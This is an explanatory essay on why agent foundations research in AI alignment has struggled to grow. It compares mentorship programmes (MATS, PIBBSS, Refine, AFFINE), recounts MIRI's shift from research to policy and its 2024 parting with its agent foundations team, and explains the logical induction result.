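1. Tell a concrete story. A host wants ten people in the same room on one night. If each could spend the evening in a hundred ways, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, and the host wants one of a tiny number of them.
2. Make a concrete claim. The host has to send everyone the same time and place, because the party fails if half the guests get a different invitation.
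3. State the claim generally. To steer part of the world into a small set of its possible states, a system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction".
4. Say what kind of mathematical object each part of the claim is, and what properties it has. Here each action might have to score near the top on a measure of how well its result fits the states in which the party takes place.
5. Vary the example. Anything that can change in the story should be able to change in the mathematics, and anything fixed in the story should stay fixed.

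In another exercise, the fellows built a "game tree" of alignment, listing strategies, the ways each could fail, possible repairs, and the ways those repairs could fail. Any solution probably has to deal with a difficulty that appears on many branches, so trainees can use the tree to choose a problem without asking a senior person. However, many of the roughly 15 people who built the tree in a shared document found it unmanageable.

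Wentworth cited Christiano as evidence that the exercise works. Christiano had spent years on approaches that Wentworth considered dead ends, then adopted a similar method and within months reached the problem about matching concepts. The example is persuasive only to someone who already agrees with Wentworth about which problem is central. If he is wrong, the method may just lead trainees to his conclusion faster.

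Only three weeks of the three-month programme went to training. Wentworth estimated that he would need "more like a year" to produce researchers with his own range of skills. Fellows would need much more technical knowledge and long practice on hard problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems, including the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved question about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. He insisted on trying to solve a hard problem outright, even though the attempt would probably fail, because someone who aims only to make progress can avoid the hard part.

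Wentworth ran a six-week version of the training online that autumn. A participant, Rohan, kept a day-by-day record, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The group met four times a week, usually for about an hour, for roughly 24 hours in total. Rohan enjoyed looking for a mathematical definition of the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and found the problem surprisingly tractable. He made much less progress in the week on experiments. When participants had to invent and prove a conjecture, he could not quickly think of a suitable one and used a statement that did not really make sense.

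In a comment on the record, Wentworth said this was the one workshop he had got wrong. Many participants had defined a concept without claiming that anything followed from it. He had not made it clear enough that a conjecture needs one set of properties to assume and another to derive. The exercise had gone differently with people he had selected in other ways, so how much a trainee can learn in an afternoon evidently depends on the trainee. In the last week Rohan had to plan his own work, and felt unable to make a great plan because he did not know how to divide his time between learning and research. He was one beginner with a few dozen hours of teaching, so his difficulty shows how far the short course took him, but not what a year with Wentworth could achieve.

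### What the alumni surveys leave out

MATS appears to have followed up its alumni more thoroughly than MIRI did its fellows. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024) covers survey responses from 72 people, or 46% of alumni from the first four programmes. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control (preventing harm from AI systems that may be misaligned), and another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently.

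In the survey, "independently" describes how people worked, not how well they chose their problems. Someone living on a grant may still be finishing a project their mentor devised, while an employee may set their own research direction. The 29% therefore cannot be used to estimate p, the share of apprentices who become independent researchers. Neither can the figures for the 36 fellows in a 2024 extension phase. MATS found that 75% of them had published results in some form, and that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months.

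A survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, 106 of whom MATS could assign to a recent cohort. In each cohort, at least 83% of respondents reported a job at an AI safety organisation. MATS warned that responding was voluntary and that successful, engaged alumni were more likely to respond. It also counted blank answers as negative, which could make some of the figures too low. The figures for the latest cohort are 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier laboratories, so the categories must overlap, and the survey categories don't identify what anyone works on.

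Respondents named better research or technical skills 32 times, more than any other single benefit of MATS. They named a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from a mentor 21 times. MATS concluded that connections and validation mattered more than skills, which is true only if those last three benefits are counted together. The counts reflect respondents' own opinions about what helped them.

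MATS's tables group alumni by cohort, not by mentor or subject, so readers can't tell how many of Wentworth's fellows continued in agent foundations. A fellow who spent a summer on agent foundations and then took an interpretability job at a large AI company would count as a success on every measure of employment. That is reasonable for a programme that serves AI safety as a whole, but the outcome that matters most here is whether fellows stay in agent foundations.

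Individual cases are only a partial substitute. Paul Rapoport attended MATS and another fellowship, and stayed close enough to theory for AFFINE to announce him as a mentor for its 2026 seminar, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate. Lucius Bushnaq, who later mentored at the seminar, wrote under the proposal that MATS graduates often seemed not to have heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard. If that is typical, MATS may prepare people well for existing projects but give them little help in deciding which projects are needed.

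### PIBBSS and researchers from other sciences

Rapoport's other fellowship was PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems). It recruits people from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature, usually with a PhD or more experience, and pairs them with alignment researchers. Most fellows already know how to do research in another subject and mainly need help with the new problems. In the growth model, this is closer to bringing in self-starters from elsewhere than to training beginners.

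PIBBSS reported on all twelve fellows in its three-month London programme in 2024. Two projects were close to agent foundations. Magdalena Wache developed a mathematical account of how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another, and Mateusz Bagiński investigated basic concepts of mind and agency. Most of the others worked on language models or the mathematics of machine learning. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who worked on safety guarantees for AI agents, was offered a postdoctoral post. Shaun Raviv used the time to prepare for journalism about AI safety.

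PIBBSS reported more polished research than in 2023, and also more work on present-day machine learning systems. It wanted a better balance between theoretical and technical work in future. The shift could reflect who applied, but we would also expect it if fellows with three months preferred projects they could finish, even in a programme that sets out to be diverse.

Six of the eight mentors who rated their fellows' results gave at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. Most considered mentoring more useful than their typical work. Mentors with experienced fellows may get useful research in return for their time, so supervision may be less of a burden than in the growth model. One fellow, Yevgeny Liokumovich, was already an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and was considering supervising PhD students in AI safety.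 Recruiting a few people like him could add mentor capacity faster than training graduates from the beginning, though his project was on the mathematics of learning rather than agent foundations.

### AFFINE and teaching by peers

Benson-Tilsen mentored Bagiński at PIBBSS. By early 2026 Bagiński was organising his own programme, the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar. It ran from 28 April to 28 May in a château at Hostačov, in the Czech countryside near Prague. A private funder paid for it, and about thirty people took part. So many people applied that AFFINE also opened an online version.

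AFFINE's organisers thought there were too few good mentors for every participant to have one. In their retrospective, they said a bigger problem was that learning from a single mentor discourages the initiative people need to open up new directions in a field. They therefore had the participants teach one another. According to AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, a participant would pick a topic, read about it, discuss it with others and then teach it, usually to one person at a time. An app let people mark which topics they could explain. Nineteen mentors contributed talks, workshops or personal advice, but the organisers had planned for only two to be there full-time. One of the nineteen was Linda Linsefors, who had been through Refine.

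Peer teaching lets a group explain more without using more of its senior people's time. It works best for things that somebody in the room already understands, such as Löb's theorem or the standard objections to a proposal. It is less clear that beginners can teach each other to judge which problems matter, since they may share the same mistakes. Mayer raised a similar concern about the proposal before the seminar. He thought it left out the mental skills that alignment research requires, such as noticing one's own confusion or continuing when there is no obvious next step, and he doubted that studying the literature would produce them. Bagiński replied that understanding past failures was a good start and that the organisers would put a lot of effort into passing on research skills, though he did not expect most people to acquire them.

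AFFINE did not ask for new research. Benson-Tilsen had warned that even presentations of what people had learned could turn into pressure to publish. He suggested giving full credit to someone who presented a basic question they had thought about for a long time and explained why the obvious answers failed. The organisers still ran into this pressure, because participants did not believe that nobody was judging their output and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant recalled a compulsory session halfway through where the organisers told everybody to stop focusing on visible results. The organisers eventually found it worked best to say directly that they wanted ambitious theory and nothing that anyone could finish in a month.

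People also disagreed about who should attend. The organisers wanted people who worked well in a group, but the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this was a poor way to find outstanding scientists. One organiser answered that they meant to exclude people who were recklessly disruptive, or overconfident and incurious, and to keep those who disagreed because they were trying to find the truth. Some participants did not want to be researchers, and came from or hoped to enter governance and public communication. The organisers first considered this a flaw in a theory seminar but later decided to include such people deliberately. Thirty is therefore too large a denominator for calculating the share of participants who became independent researchers.

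A month after the seminar, participants gave it average ratings out of ten of 9.1 for their willingness to recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment, 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity and 8.1 for its effect on their mental state. On average, they were still in touch with 7.3 people they had met there.

These ratings are good evidence that people enjoyed the month and thought they had learned something, but not that anyone had become independent. That only becomes clear after a person has chosen a problem and worked on it for a while. LaVictoire, for instance, learned of the fatal flaw in his first attempt at program cooperation four months after posting it, so a survey after one month would have missed it. Refine's participants were enthusiastic too, but Shimi judged that none of them had reached his target. AFFINE's organisers told readers that the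 numbers don't matter and that they could not measure what they cared about most, whether participants had come to think more freely.

Bagiński and his colleagues had hoped to follow the seminar with an 11-month fellowship for about ten people, with the whole programme costing up to $1.6 million. Benson-Tilsen supported this because learning to work on the core problems probably takes several years with little feedback, and he feared that the foundations laid in a month might otherwise be wasted. Rapoport thought a year could burn people out unless the organisers ran it exceptionally well. After the seminar, AFFINE still wanted to set up a longer fellowship and was talking to PIBBSS about working together. It told potential funders that a second seminar was scheduled for January 2027, while its retrospective said the next one could be as early as the end of 2026. It does not appear to have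 opened applications for the second seminar or the fellowship by early October 2026.

The organisers also thought this kind of training had become more urgent, because AI models were getting very good at well-specified problems with easily checked answers, including technical mathematics. Demski had told them that a recent model, unlike earlier ones, let him keep making progress. They argued that if this continues, the shortage will be of people who can find the right question. An AI assistant might also give a lone theorist some of the feedback that Shimi's newcomers lacked, at least on whether a proof is correct.

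### Comparing the programmes

The number of mentors per trainee varies widely between these programmes, but so do the subjects, the trainees' experience and the definition of success. MATS has far more mentors per trainee than Refine had, and its alumni have a much better employment record, but we can't tell from this whether more mentoring produces more independent researchers, because MATS mostly trains people for work with clearer standards. The main part of each programme also lasted three months or less, whereas Wentworth wanted a year and an ordinary scientific apprenticeship takes several. A direct test of the mentor explanation would be to give a few strong trainees regular attention from a senior agent foundations researcher for two or three years, then follow their work after the mentor stepped back. The MATS extension comes closest in length, at up to 15 months in total, but its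 published results do not separate agent foundations from other subjects.

| Programme | Mentors and trainees | Length | Aim | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | 1 generalist mentor for 5 trainees (0.2 each) | 3 months | researchers with radically new agendas | 0 of 5 on that aim; 2 pursuing their own ideas, 1 still developing one, 1 in field-building, 1 wanting more training |
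| Wentworth's MATS stream, summer 2022 | 1 lead mentor; about 15 people in one exercise | 3 months, including 3 weeks of training | strong researchers working in teams of three | no figures by stream |
| PIBBSS, 2024 | at least 9 mentors for 12 fellows (0.75 or more each) | 3 months | bringing researchers from other sciences into AI safety | 2 of 12 projects close to agent foundations; 6 of 8 mentors rated results 7 out of 10 or higher |
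| MATS, 2026 | about 100 mentors for 120 fellows (0.83 each) | 12 weeks, plus an optional 6 to 12 months | AI safety researchers in many subjects | in a 2025 survey of earlier cohorts, at least 83% of respondents in each worked at AI safety organisations; no breakdown by subject |
| AFFINE, 2026 | 19 mentors for about 30 participants (0.63 each), with 2 planned full-time | 1 month | deep understanding of the alignment problem | average recommendation of 9.1 out of 10 after a month; too early to judge independence |

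## MIRI's withdrawal from technical research

MIRI was better placed than any of these programmes to give trainees years of close supervision, because it employed several senior agent foundations researchers at once. But from 2017 it put more and more of its effort elsewhere, first into a different kind of technical research, which it mostly kept private. Its leaders later lost hope that technical research would produce results in time.

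### The research programme that began in 2017

MIRI called 2017 a big transitional year because its new projects depended much more on hands-on programming. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described the purpose of these projects but withheld the technical details. The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind most modern machine learning. In gradient descent, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors, which can produce a capable system without anyone understanding how it works. MIRI wanted a method that was just as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand from the start. It did not aim to make this method faster or easier to use than existing machine learning.

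The new programme had the same purpose as agent foundations. Soares called this purpose deconfusion, meaning becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense all the time. He wrote that at ten he had no coherent idea of infinity, and neither did the best mathematicians of 1700. By 20 he did, because later mathematicians had worked out the concepts and he could learn them. MIRI hoped to clarify ideas such as optimisation in the same way, and the new programme used software to test the researchers' intuitions.

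Soares, who ran MIRI, expected the new work to be much easier to staff than agent foundations. Until then, he said, MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with a rather unusual kind of mathematician, and new hires had needed almost the same research taste as the existing team. He said good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new programme without a PhD or research experience. Apprenticeships can teach research taste, but MIRI had mostly looked for people who already had it.

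The new directions grew out of ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, who were probably MIRI's three-person core group in 2014. Agent foundations therefore lost much of the attention of its original senior researchers while all three were still at MIRI. In the growth model, a senior researcher who changes subject counts as a departure, but the staff list would not show the change.

The older research continued. Soares called it a major focus that ran in parallel with the new work, and Garrabrant and Demski published *Embedded Agency* that autumn. In the summer of 2018 MIRI took 30 fellows, more than the 20 to 24 it had planned, and six interns. Soares recommended both programmes to mathematicians interested in agent foundations. Permanent jobs were scarcer. MIRI aimed to hire ten research staff over 2018 and 2019, but by its 2018 fundraiser the research staff had grown by two.

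### Keeping results private

Soares also announced in the post that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication would have a specific safety benefit. Researchers elsewhere were also debating whether some AI work was too dangerous to publish, but Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction it had seen.

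One of Soares's reasons was that a better theory of how to build safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought MIRI should publish its discoveries widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound to show how large the error could be. This makes calculations safer but no faster. But the discoveries might instead be like probability theory, which was central to how researchers developed machine learning, although nobody could have predicted this when mathematicians first worked it out. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make.

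Another reason was that this worry inhibited the researchers' thinking. Many of them, including Soares, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through. At closed MIRI retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, people reported being able to think more freely. Soares also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took a lot of time and did little to help them. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with observations and intuitions about electromagnetism, and most scientists lost nothing by waiting for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations.

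Soares acknowledged several drawbacks. He expected MIRI to find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people. He also expected it to help researchers elsewhere less, get less useful feedback from them, have more trouble raising money, and spend effort keeping secrets. MIRI would try to make up for some of the recruitment difficulty through its workshops, fellowships and internships. It was not very worried about helping outsiders less, and it expected to face the other drawbacks in full. Soares added that MIRI was no longer trying to build up the field, since he thought most people motivated by AI safety were already doing some kind of outreach.

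These disadvantages fell heavily on people trying to become researchers without a mentor, who need to know which problems are still open, what others have tried, and whether their own attempts are any good. For example, Soares mentioned in his post that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling agents problem. He no longer spent much time writing papers, so he said only that one would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". A student working on the Löbian obstacle that winter would have learned from the post that a solution existed, but not what it was.

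LaVictoire's work on program cooperation had depended on people posting their attempts publicly and finding each other's mistakes. Under the new policy, an outsider could still post an attempt, but the people best able to judge it might not be able to explain what they knew. People who lived elsewhere also had a harder time meeting the team, because the projects Soares considered most exciting required people to be in Berkeley.

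The policy was a default and did not stop all publication. One researcher whom MIRI funded wrote that it had no direct effect on them, because they had always used their own judgement about what to publish. But MIRI said in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that most of its research outside the engineering programme was also private by default, and that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. Outsiders could follow some of the agent foundations work but could not tell how much of it was unpublished.

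Demski later came to the opposite conclusion from Soares about how secrecy affects the speed of research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and his impression was that this slowed it down significantly. Years of secret research had left him feeling somewhat burned out. People at MIRI had always assumed that something would happen if they came up with a good enough idea, but it was never clear to him what. He still thought that some work should be secret, roughly the kind that makes AI dangerously more capable.

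Soares and Demski were both reporting impressions from inside the same organisation, and nobody ran a comparison. Soares was predicting the effects of a new policy, while Demski was judging it after more than five years. Soares's evidence was that people felt freer to think in closed rooms, which doesn't show that they found out more. Demski's account also fits the history of Feynman diagrams, which spread fastest where physicists could visit one another and talk openly about their calculations. The two men hardly disagree about recruitment, because Soares had conceded from the start that secrecy would make new researchers harder to find and assess.

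### What Soares said had failed

In December 2019 MIRI described its progress on the new programme as steady but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back these research directions and looking for others.

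Soares was writing about the private research that began in 2017 and its search for an alternative to gradient descent, though people sometimes take his words as a verdict on everything MIRI had done. In the same document, MIRI named two theoretical projects, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting public research of the year. In Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to describe the situation, whereas standard models assume it is fixed. Infra-Bayesianism describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering.

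Soares did not know whether the project had failed because of mistakes in how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the underlying theory. MIRI gave up partly because progress was too slow. Soares believed alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so a slow enough project was worth abandoning even if it might eventually have succeeded. Some of the project's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others explored new ideas.

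The failure still mattered for agent foundations. Even after it, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen. MIRI considered hosting many different approaches, which might have created places for new theorists, but this was only one of several options. In late 2025, a MIRI employee counted the agent foundations team among the organisation's clear successes and said MIRI's later big research push had produced essentially nothing. That was one employee's opinion, but it shows that the two efforts had quite different reputations inside MIRI.

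Some mentoring continued. Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI researcher, began mentoring Adam Shimi and Mark Xu in 2020, and both published work that came out of it. Two years later Shimi was running Refine and training others himself. Hubinger had twice as many trainees as a mentor has in the growth model's example. But Shimi and Xu had both worked on questions about machine learning, so neither adds to the count of agent foundations researchers.

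### A team that stopped recruiting

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for better plans, wrote up its views, and supported both agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. A staff member said during this period that Soares and Yudkowsky knew of no research direction promising enough to work on themselves, but that various researchers were pursuing their own ideas and MIRI was as good a place as any to host them. The staff member thought a good way to find something better would be for hundreds of people to try hundreds of different approaches.

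MIRI did not try to hire such people for agent foundations. MIRI (2024) said in a footnote to its next strategy statement that the agent foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, but that "we didn't put any effort into trying to expand the team". MIRI often encouraged researchers and engineers to apply to Redwood Research, another alignment organisation, if they did not obviously fit the "far more unusual and constrained research niches at MIRI".

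MIRI was not looking for candidates or apprentices during those two years, which is enough to explain why its agent foundations team did not grow. Its stable headcount in this period is therefore not evidence that good candidates were missing or that apprentices kept failing. It is less clear when MIRI stopped looking, but it ran a summer fellowship with 31 participants in 2019, so it had been looking for theorists until at least shortly before the pandemic.

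### The strategy of January 2024

Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, published the new strategy in January 2024. Its first objective was policy, in particular an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The second was to explain the danger to a broad audience. The third was research, which Bourgon expected to have a lower priority than the other two.

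He explained that MIRI's leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also become more hopeful about politics. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*, calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, had been the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader had opened by asking those present how likely they thought AI was to lead to disaster. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but considered every other plan even less promising.

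In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. The median answer was nine years. Someone who began a three-year apprenticeship in early 2024 would have finished in early 2027, with between five and six years left to contribute before the median date. Even if each mentor in the growth model's example took two apprentices instead of one, the group would need at least 21 years to double without self-starters. Leaders who believed the poll had little reason to use their best researchers' time on training, even if they thought the training would work.

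Soares and Yudkowsky went further than the rest of the organisation. According to another footnote, they believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways of enhancing human minds first, for example by running them on computers, and then leave alignment to the enhanced people. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope.

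Lisa Thiergart, who was then building MIRI's new technical governance team, recorded her dissent in the document. She agreed that MIRI could help with policy and communication in the short term, but thought that research was its greater strength in the medium to long term and should remain a substantial focus. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and to work on areas such as safety standards. Over the following one to three years, she expected to have more influence on the leaders of AI laboratories and on academic opinion than on regulation.

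Thiergart's alternative would also have changed agent foundations, because she thought the team's experience could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulation. The disagreement she recorded was therefore about research in general, and nobody in the document argued for recruiting more people like Garrabrant and Demski.

### The decision of June 2024

In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI advanced, they became increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work yielding significant results in time and moved on to other priorities. MIRI praised the team for some "stellar work" and for truly attempting one of humanity's most important challenges.

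MIRI's senior leaders had considered at least two alternatives. They could keep the team and change what it worked on, or make it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which an established nonprofit gives a project a legal home and handles its donations. The team would then have had restricted funding, meaning money donors gave specifically for its work, as another group called AI Impacts already did. The newsletter said only that parting ways "made the most sense".

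LessWrong readers who discussed the newsletter were divided. One asked why MIRI wanted a pause in AI development if not to use the extra time for something in particular, and why it would not at least host the people working on these problems if they needed solving. The reader anticipated the answer that smarter humans would solve alignment later, and argued that those people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible. The reader also asked whether anyone knew how Garrabrant, Demski and the others were "going to eat".

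Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more in future. Its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to want to keep supporting it themselves, though he thought it was good on balance that the research existed. This explains why MIRI would not pay for the team, but it is a less convincing reason to refuse fiscal sponsorship, where other people would have paid.

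Another reader drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the field should keep theorists ready for a time when AI systems could help with research, but decided not to publish it after talking to the team. An institution devoted to agent foundations could raise money, control its budget and choose its agenda, instead of belonging to an organisation that had lost faith in its work. Someone else thought that separation would help both sides, because MIRI could take more controversial political positions and the researchers could approach funders who disagreed with those positions.

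These arguments for the split depended on the team finding a new home. The reader who had drafted the letter spent several weeks trying to arrange one, and thought an umbrella organisation for individual researchers was the most likely short-term solution. The team had not yet settled on a leader or a shared agenda. Others in the discussion opposed pushing for an agenda because they thought the researchers would do better following their own ideas. This may be true of the research, but funders usually want somebody to be responsible for the money, and newcomers need somewhere to apply.

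### What MIRI could afford

MIRI was not short of money when it made this decision. Its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, and fell to a low of $5.4 million in 2022 after it scaled back its research. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and to end the year with $16 million in reserve, partly because its investments had done well.

The reserves came largely from a few big donors. In its 2020 statement, MIRI reported $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and about $1.1 million from others. SFF had just awarded it another $563,000. Open Philanthropy had given more than 60% of the total of about $6.9 million. MIRI decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter because it wanted to make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. It held no formal fundraiser in the following years either,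 and explained that it had not needed one after the support it received in 2020 and 2021, and with a smaller alignment programme.

When the team left, MIRI had not run a formal public appeal for more than four years. The researchers had worked throughout that time for an employer with a large bank balance, and few of them had probably had much recent practice raising money for agent foundations. This may have made leaving harder than losing a salary alone would have.

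MIRI was starting other teams at the same time, so its leaders were not choosing between agent foundations and bankruptcy. An earlier 2024 newsletter from MIRI announced a technical AI governance research team, with Thiergart and Peter Barnett as its first members, and a plan to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year. Late in 2024, in the discussion under a post by Roko (2024), a member of MIRI's communications team described MIRI's remaining alignment research as "much less than before".

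By the end of 2025 MIRI's finances were tighter. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and have $10 million left, and it launched its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. SFF offered to match the first $1.6 million. MIRI planned to grow mostly in communications and governance. It had also begun to train newcomers again, this time in governance, where its researchers were supervising junior researchers through outside programmes and planned to do more.

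### The team without an employer

Demski wrote his appeal for funding a little over a month after he lost his job. He had already lost a lot of research time to the decision, spending much of the first half of 2024 taking part in MIRI's deliberations and later applying for grants and looking for work. He had not found funding, but for his sanity he was mostly taking a break from worrying about it and going back to research. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to carry on with roughly what he had been doing, so he planned to keep working on tiling agents.

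Demski asked readers to support him through Patreon, a website where people pledge monthly sums to someone whose work they like. One commenter calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest level to make up a salary. That level seems to have been $50 a month at first, so 200 supporters would have brought in $120,000 a year before fees. Demski added a $500 level and somebody promptly took it, but that came to only $6,000 a year. Another commenter suggested applying through a different site so that American donors could deduct their gifts from tax. MIRI had handled such matters for its researchers, and Demski now had to handle them himself.

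Demski also hoped to publish more, though this might depend on a future employer, and had started holding some of his research calls as public discussions, which he felt were going well. Such calls could be useful to newcomers because they show how an experienced researcher tries out an idea and drops it, which rarely appears in a finished paper. They take little extra time from the researcher, but a listener gets much less individual correction than an apprentice would, and Demski could only continue the calls if somebody paid him.

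The hoped-for institution did not appear quickly. AFFINE, short for Agent Foundations Field Network, applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received only fairly small amounts. Someone involved later reported that the researchers still had no shared institution and seemed likely to keep applying for money separately. AFFINE did find a private funder for its 2026 seminar. A month of training was evidently easier to fund than years of work by several theorists, though the two applications went to different funders at different times.

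Separate grants are a poor basis for apprenticeship. A researcher who doesn't know whether there will be money next year cannot responsibly promise someone three years of supervision, and an individual grant seldom includes a trainee's salary. In the growth model, losing the institution lowers m, the number of apprentices per senior researcher, even if the whole team stays in the field. It probably also raises a, the rate at which people leave, because some will eventually take secure jobs in other fields.

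Some former MIRI researchers have continued to teach. Demski co-wrote *Understanding Trust* with Rapoport, later a mentor at AFFINE's seminar, and Benson-Tilsen mentored Bagiński, who became one of the seminar's organisers. Rapoport and Bagiński also had other training, so former MIRI researchers can take only part of the credit, and neither arrangement amounted to the years of supervision that MIRI could once have offered. It is unclear who has paid for Demski's research since 2024. Less is known about Garrabrant, the only team member MIRI named when it announced the decision. It is unclear whether he has an employer or supervises anyone.

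## Whether the problems themselves prevented growth

MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because they no longer expected the research to produce significant results in time, not because they had run out of mentors. Soares and Yudkowsky had helped to start the work and had done some of it themselves, so their pessimism is serious evidence that the problems were very hard.

Leaders working to a deadline might drop a problem on which a hundred people could make steady progress, so their decision to drop it is only limited evidence about whether the field could have grown. Many sciences have grown for decades without solving their central problems. Difficulty explains a lack of growth only if it keeps new people from doing anything useful.

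Hard problems could prevent growth by leaving beginners without work they can finish. A PhD student in an established branch of mathematics can extend a known theorem to a new case, find out within months whether the approach works, and produce a result others can use. The Löbian obstacle offers fewer pieces of that size. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions in 2013, and 12 years later Demski and colleagues still described their own results as sketches. An apprentice on such a project may learn a great deal without producing a finished result.

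### What logical induction achieved

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is a good test of this explanation because in it MIRI's researchers solved a large part of a problem on their original agenda, how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because in logic any statement implies every true statement. Probability theory requires that whenever A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating any digits. Scholars have known about this problem since at least 1950.

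Garrabrant and his co-authors treated the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner sets prices for shares in mathematical sentences. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Traders look for mistakes in the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit the market with a strategy that a computer can work out efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

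For example, suppose the reasoner prices a sentence and its negation at 40 cents each. A trader who buys one share of each pays 80 cents for a pair that must be worth $1, and doesn't need to know what the sentence means. A logical inductor has to stop making this mistake, because repeating it every day would guarantee the trader a profit of $20 after 100 days, and the profit would keep growing.

A similar argument shows that a logical inductor eventually makes up its mind about every sentence:

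1. Suppose the price of a sentence never settles, and instead keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever.
2. A trader can buy a share each time the price is below 40 cents and sell it when the price is above 60, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle.
3. The trader never owns more than one share. Without this limit, it might buy ten shares in one cycle, a hundred in the next and a thousand after that, and its possible losses would grow too.
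4. With the limit, its profits grow forever while its risk stays fixed, so it exploits the market.
5. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price has to settle.

The market also has to price sentences about their own prices, such as "This sentence's price will be below 50 cents today." If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. The solution was to require every trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A fixed point theorem then guarantees that a stable set of prices exists, which may be why Garrabrant advised newcomers to study such theorems.

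The main theorem is that a computer program can meet this standard, whatever theorem prover supplies the proofs. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) listed 12 properties that earlier writers had wanted in such a reasoner. They had designed logical inductors to have only two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten followed. For example, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being 7, if nobody has a quick way to calculate it. It also expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones, a form of self-trust related to Vingean reflection.

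Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow, and nobody can compute in general how long it will take to get close to the right answer. The price of a provable sentence approaches $1, while the price of an unprovable one settles somewhere below $1. Suppose a formula gave the time any provable sentence's price takes to come within a given distance of $1. A program could then search for a proof while also searching for a distance at which the price was still too low after the stated time. One of these searches would have to succeed, so the program could tell whether any sentence was provable. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do that.

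### Whether it gave other people work

The work leading up to logical induction suggests that outsiders could finish something useful. Researchers had not agreed on what would count as a solution to logical uncertainty, so they listed properties that a solution should have. Each property gave them a definite question to ask about any proposed method. Demski made two contributions before joining MIRI. In 2012 he gave what Garrabrant and colleagues believed was the first formal statement of one of the 12 properties. A year later he and Will Sawin showed that no program could even approximate a method that Marcus Hutter and others had proposed.

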